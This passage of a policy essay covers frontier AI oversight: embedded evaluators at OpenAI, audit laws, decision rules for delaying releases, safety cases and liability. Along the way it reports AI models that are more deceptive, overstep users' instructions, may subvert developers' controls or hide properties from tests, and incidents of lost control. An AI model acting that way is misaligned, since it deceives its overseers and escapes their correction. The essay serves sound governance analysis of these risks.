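A score would help an official who receives a favourable report from an unfamiliar organisation. It could also make developers avoid evaluators with obvious conflicts of interest. But the scheme does not assign or pay evaluators, so a developer could still choose the most accommodating of those with good scores. The office also selected participants partly for their experience of evaluating such models, so it consulted many of the organisations it may later grade. This would have been hard to avoid because so few experts were available.

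### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic made a more ambitious pledge to admit *embedded* evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these evaluators as qualified outsiders with employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

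Embedded assessors appeal to regulators because they could see what no customer or test interface reveals. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a white paper from 21 September, points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and control models internally. It recommends starting with how a company monitors its own agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

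AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is mostly about the evaluators' position within the company. It calls for evaluators to keep editorial control of their reports, have as much access as highly privileged staff, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. It also calls for companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be protected against retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding should continue even if their findings are unflattering. Such funding would remove part of the r × V problem, but the company would still control future access.

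#### Checking claims one by one

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This suits regulators, who often receive such claims without the evidence. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine four:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
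2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The second claim has all the weaknesses of clean tests, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. The third concerns real events, so an evaluator with complete logs can examine what the models did, and one clear counterexample would refute the claim.

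Independent investigations are difficult because there is so much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The three investigators had six days on site, or 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people will have four months, or about 500 working days if all of them work full time. They will still have to rely on software to search the logs, but they will have far more time to check what it finds.

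#### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the published terms, the pilots fall short of the Forum's conditions.

| | Forum's minimum | Transluce's pilot | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not specified | six weeks | four months |
| Models and records | whatever senior staff doing comparable work can see | a handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
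| Talking to staff | directly and one-to-one | researchers who can provide context | pre-approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI |
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | a short list of critical interests, for a limited time | intellectual property and other non-public information | confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist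 yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The assessors will also examine only a narrow range of subjects. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire, a specialist in model internals, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most serious omission for a regulator, because the Californian law forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they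 do so.

The first phase of OpenAI's outside assessments concentrates on alignment and safeguards, a narrower scope than the company's earlier plan. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four kinds of assessment that OpenAI announced in September, including tests of dangerous capabilities and investigations of critical incidents.

Altman's pledge has therefore not been met so far, but the pilots are still worth having. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model and the raw chains of thought, and OpenAI plans to follow its six-week assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027.

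#### Who may publish what

Redaction matters more for embedded evaluators than for ordinary ones because nearly everything they see is non-public. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of any non-public information and bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. Transluce may say publicly whether these restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it asked for and was refused.

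Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories.

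Employees may also be reluctant to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Other staff will have noticed the dismissals. All three researchers consider the pilots a retreat from Altman's promise, though they have an obvious grievance.

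OpenAI has its own reason for caution, since a candid public report could become evidence in a lawsuit. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued the company in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The full, unredacted version of Transluce's findings goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms don't provide for giving a copy to any regulator. The AI Office could probably get one if it knew to ask, because OpenAI receives the report before publication and the office can demand information from providers.

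#### Is anyone in place yet?

Independent evaluators are only just beginning to supply what regulators lack. Transluce's access was due to start in early December 2026, and no embedded assessor at OpenAI appears to have published findings by then. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and another on tests, internal use and detectability.

The AI Office treats most of these disputes as open in its call for participants, dated 27 November. It will hold an online workshop in January 2027 and wants proposals on how long evaluators should stay, which internal records they should see, and who settles disagreements over scope. It also asks on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators publicly. The workshop will gather expert opinion but won't create any rights. The timing is good, though, because the first OpenAI pilot will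 end at about the same time.

### Laws that require or regulate audits

Illinois goes furthest in making audits compulsory, requiring them every year from 2028 under SB 315. Annual audits give auditors a steady income, so it matters more who chooses them. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, an auditor who finds fault risks losing the next year's fee. A state that wanted to avoid the old Gujarat system would have to assign the auditors, or at least pay them.

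California has started by regulating the evaluators. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly who worked on the legislation, acknowledges that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest. A register makes evaluators easier to identify, and standards can exclude the worst of them, but the companies still hire the evaluators who assess them. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators.

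The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, so they show what the accord can mean in practice:

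| Question | Answer in OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies devices and workspace |
| Who sees the result? | the public sees redacted reports; a board committee sees Transluce's full findings |

Transluce removes the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but someone else then has to fund its work. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Publishing the donors' holdings would be an easy remedy, but public funding would be better. A levy on developers could provide that funding without giving them a say in who receives it.

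### Too few people and too many secrets

Even a well-designed law needs people to carry out the audits. Apollo Research is assigning six people to four claims at one company. The same work at all six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people at once, and would leave biology, hacking and security against theft uncovered. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations share the work through subcontracts and consortia, and calls for the number of auditors to grow quickly. The cooling-off periods it also recommends would slow this growth, because many qualified people work for developers. In the meantime, Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it.

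Embedding evaluators eases developers' worry about leaks, because no copy of the model has to leave the company's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers, and that they can share especially sensitive material with a few members of the audit team under a strict non-disclosure agreement. But embedding may also let the company observe the evaluators. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI could in principle see which records they open. When the Commission tests a model itself, it can order the provider to switch off logging, whereas a private evaluator would have to negotiate for that.

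People may also read more into a favourable audit than the science can support. A company could advertise that independent experts had examined its model, and few customers would ask what the experts had examined. Assurance levels could help, since readers would at least know from an AAL-1 label that the auditors had accepted much of what the company told them without checking it. Auditors could also keep their conclusions narrow. After four months, for example, Apollo might be able to report that it had searched the records of certain models over a stated period and found no attempt at subversion. A regulator could use that finding, and could ask a second team to search the same records.

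## What should a regulator do when the evidence is inconclusive?

If a regulator delays a model until the evidence improves, it may hold back a harmless and useful product, but if it lets the model go ahead, it may allow harm that a few more months of work would have prevented. Officials often can't tell from today's tests which mistake they are about to make, so they need a way to decide under uncertainty.

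### When is a delay worth its cost?

A simple rule is to delay a model when the expected damage exceeds the cost of the delay:

p × D > C

Here p is the probability that the model causes serious damage if the company releases it now, D is the size of that damage, and C is the total loss from the delay, including what users lose by waiting. The rule assumes that the delay would prevent the damage. Dividing both sides by D shows that, under this rule, the regulator should delay the release if p is greater than C/D.

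Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and the damage would be $50 billion (both figures are invented). The cut-off is then 1/50, or 2%. Suppose also that a model with the hidden property from the earlier Bayesian example would cause this damage. After one clean test, the chance that a model had the property was 1.1% if no model hides it, and 5.8% if half of the models with the property always hide it. The expected damage is $0.55 billion at 1.1% and $2.9 billion at 5.8%, so the regulator should allow the release at 1.1% and delay it at 5.8%. The test result is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how often models hide the property, which the test can't measure.

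The same figures show when more testing would help. The probability reaches 2% after one clean test if about 9% of the models with the property hide it, but after many clean tests it reaches 2% only if about 18% do. An official who estimates this share at between 9% and 18% therefore has a reason to ask for more tests of the same kind. If the estimate is above 18%, no number of clean tests would justify a release, and the official needs different evidence, such as records of how the model behaved when used inside the company.

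One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether governments could license AI models as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines. They point out that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established statistics for them. The harms from advanced AI involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning there is no sound basis for assigning probabilities to them.

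This is a good reason not to present a figure like 5.8% as a measurement. But officials can estimate the cut-off without knowing the probability of harm, then ask how confident they are that the probability is below it. If the damage could be 1,000 times the cost of a delay, the cut-off is 0.1%, and few current tests could justify confidence that the probability is that low. If the damage could be only five times the cost, the cut-off is 20%, and modest evidence is enough. Officials who refuse to estimate the probability still have to allow the release or delay it, and allowing it only makes sense if the probability is below the cut-off.

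### Making the developer prove its case

Inconclusive evidence leads to a release if the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, but to a delay if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough. Developers would present that proof in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

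It makes sense to put the burden on the developer, which has most of the information and can produce more. Carpenter and Ezell describe a further advantage in medicine. Drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the agency's standard is higher than their own, and they try to keep its trust because they will need its approval for their next drug. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so they would have at least as much reason to keep a regulator's trust. But under a licensing system, officials must also be able to identify the product and see when a company is developing and testing it. That is much harder when the product is a model that keeps changing and may be used only inside the company.

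Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, with a justification for each, and that outside experts review them. To conclude from a test that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer has to make at least three assumptions:

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting by itself |
|---|---|---|
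| evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | may be justifiable with expert help, though hard for well-resourced attackers | much harder, because the model may find routes that people miss |
| a model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task | potentially justifiable | unclear how anyone could justify it |
| evaluators brought out enough of the model's ability | may be justifiable if they have better access than users | unclear how anyone could justify it |

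Predicting the dangers of future models takes seven more assumptions, for example that developers track everything that makes models more capable.

A conclusion that depends on several assumptions is less certain than any one of them. If three independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 73%. For ten, it is 35%. If any assumption is false, the tests don't show that the model is safe, although it may still be.

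Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also think many of these assumptions can't be justified today, so their rule would probably stop most work on leading models immediately. Under the decision rule, that is right only if the possible damage is enormous compared with the losses from stopping. A regulator who doubts this could still require developers to declare their assumptions, which takes little effort and gives reviewers specific points to challenge.

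OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and another before its public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

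However, OpenAI judges its own cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This may well make the company more careful, but a burden of proof normally requires convincing someone else, so a regulator or an independent auditor would have to be able to reject the case.

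Officials would also have to understand a company's safety case. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses *information capture*, in which regulated companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. A thousand-page safety case could easily give a company that control over a small office. A page limit would help, as would paying an independent expert to look for the weakest assumption in the case.

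### Acting on warning signs set in advance

A regulator can also decide in advance how it will respond to particular test results. People who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does, and a company will find it harder to explain away a bad result after promising to act on it. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish "red lines", beyond which development must stop, from "yellow lines", beyond which it may continue only with extreme caution.

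Developers' own capability thresholds already work partly like this. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached its Critical level for hacking. OpenAI didn't wait for proof, but it also gave no measurable condition for restarting the run. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment" first, without specifying how much. A regulator who sets a trigger should therefore also specify what evidence would end the delay.

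OpenAI's rule for monitoring its agents is more precise. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a small-scale burden of proof, since staff must pause the activity if they remain uncertain. The rule is reasonable even when most alerts are false, because a short pause does far less harm than a break-in. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computation it covers.

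Triggers help only if they leave enough time to respond. Suppose a warning ability appears six months before the dangerous one. A developer tests every four months, takes one month to analyse the results and needs three months to add safeguards. In the worst case, the warning ability appears just after a test and the safeguards arrive eight months later, two months too late. With monthly tests, they would arrive within five months. These figures are invented, and the real gap may be much shorter, so a regulator can also require developers to prepare the safeguards in advance.

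A company that stops alone may also lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and overstepped users' instructions more often. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described this as a normal business decision, since users wouldn't have liked the model. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that customers wanted and that only might be dangerous. Thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. If the companies shared triggers for stopping, each would lose less ground by doing so, although they would still be writing the rules for themselves.

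### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build AI models, to avoid much of the uncertainty about individual models. The rules could apply, for example, to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They would cover how a company trains, tests, secures and uses all its models.

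They compare AI models to bank products because a model's safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug normally doesn't become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

This approach would cover dangers that no test of a single model can reveal. A foreign state might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Two fairly safe models might be dangerous together, for example if a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons could consult a weaker model that had it. Officials also wouldn't have to decide what counts as a new model, because the company would report at regular intervals and whenever it made a major decision that could increase the risk. Unlike a trigger based on finding dangerous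 abilities, a company-based trigger gives developers no reason to avoid looking for them.

A company could try to stay under the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies that spend less than the threshold. This gap is serious because a small company can use distillation to copy much of a large model's ability cheaply.

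Good procedures also don't settle what to do about a particular release, because an inspector may be satisfied with everything a company does and still face a model whose test results are inconclusive. In September 2026, Lehane called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This approach can be combined with regulation based on spending. A company's spending could determine whether it has to report to the regulator, and its models' capabilities could determine which safeguards it needs.

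### Relying on liability and rules for particular uses

A government could instead let developers release any model they like and make them pay for any damage. Developers, who know the most about their models, would then have to estimate the risk. In the invented example, a developer that bore the full cost of a delay and had to pay for all $50 billion of damage would have the same 2% cut-off as the regulator.

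In practice, the company's cut-off would probably be higher. A company with only $20 billion can't pay more than that, so its cut-off would be 5%. If victims also had only a 50% chance of proving which model harmed them, the company would expect to pay $10 billion, and its cut-off would rise to 10%. It would then release the model with a 5.8% risk, which the regulator would have delayed. Liability therefore works best when victims can trace the damage to a particular model and the company can afford to pay for it.

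Liability can also discourage companies from recording dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. A duty to document risks would make it harder for companies to avoid creating such evidence. The paper also suggests letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, which would give judges a standard of reasonable care in a field with few precedents. Governments can use both liability and approval, which Carpenter and Ezell note coexist in many industries.

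Another alternative is to regulate particular uses of AI, but such rules can apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. Better drafting could have avoided that result. Their more important objection is that some dangerous tendencies develop during training, and users have little ability to detect them.

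### Does the evidence have to come first?

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. The same year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard.

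Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent anyone from obtaining it, because companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to disclose it. They also note that a cancer doctor advised the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and that industries used similar arguments to delay action on acid rain and climate change.

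A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Even if the flights had been independent and equally risky, nine successes would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing a certain model is substantive, while duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents are process rules. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing evidence. In the decision rule, C is small for a process rule, so a small probability of harm is enough to justify it.

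They list 15 goals for process rules and judged in February 2025 that the EU fully met nine, while the UK and the United States met one each. They call the downside of registering too many companies practically negligible. This slightly understates the problem, because unneeded reports can overwhelm a small office, but registering too many companies still does far less harm than delaying a leading model.

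Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but having them doesn't make the argument wrong. In 2025 the 17 and three others declared such ties and recommended measures much like those their critics proposed: tests before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

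The two groups now seem to agree on most process rules. They have not settled how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model, and neither group gives a figure. One starting point is the cut-off C/D, which requires stronger evidence when a restriction costs more and weaker evidence when the possible damage is greater.

### The case against restricting development

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that governments can restrain the development of AI at all. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, sees three obstacles:

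- *Verification.* A nuclear weapons programme needs factories and materials that inspectors can find, but a training run on rented computers looks much like weather forecasting.
- *Self-interest.* AI brings military and economic power, so countries will break any agreement that costs them much, and those that obey will fall behind.
- *Benefits.* Limits on development would also delay better diagnoses, medicines and harvests, so voters wouldn't support them for long.

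A domestic AI regulator also has less leverage than a bank supervisor. Banks need charters and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model's weights.

In the decision rule, these arguments count as a higher cost of delay and a smaller benefit from it. Suppose a foreign rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, so a delay prevents only a quarter of the expected damage. The cut-off in the invented example then rises from 2% to 8%, so the regulator should allow the release at 5.8%.

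The verification argument is strong for small models, but much weaker for leading ones. Koonin writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough for a determined developer. But training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that moved abroad would also still want American and European customers. Some harm also comes from a company's own conduct. Better containment of OpenAI's tests in July would have protected Hugging Face, whatever developers in other countries were doing.

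Koonin is less sceptical in his recommendations than his argument suggests. He wants developers in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He also sees merit in letting that body require safeguards before a problem becomes a public crisis. He objects mainly to approval before release and to global restraint, and his objections give little reason to oppose duties to report or to declare assumptions.

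Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, instead criticizes the Act for treating unsettled ideas as settled. She argues that "general-purpose AI" is a legal invention, a term researchers hardly used before, and that experts still dispute what "systemic risk" means. In her view, officials who treat systemic risk as a technical property of a model will focus on technical compliance and overlook the institutions and conditions that determine whether harm occurs. She would prefer provisional categories that a multidisciplinary body regularly revises.

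Her warning about rigid categories is fair, but a regulator can't send an information request to an undefined group of companies. Misclassifying borderline cases also does less harm under process rules, where the usual result is some unnecessary paperwork. The Act is also less narrowly technical than she suggests. The recital she quotes lists a model's reach, its access to tools and how its developer releases it among the influences on systemic risk, and all of these depend on how people use the model. The Commission can already revise the compute threshold by itself, but changing the definition of a general-purpose model would take new legislation. A fixed date for reviewing the definitions would therefore address much of her concern.
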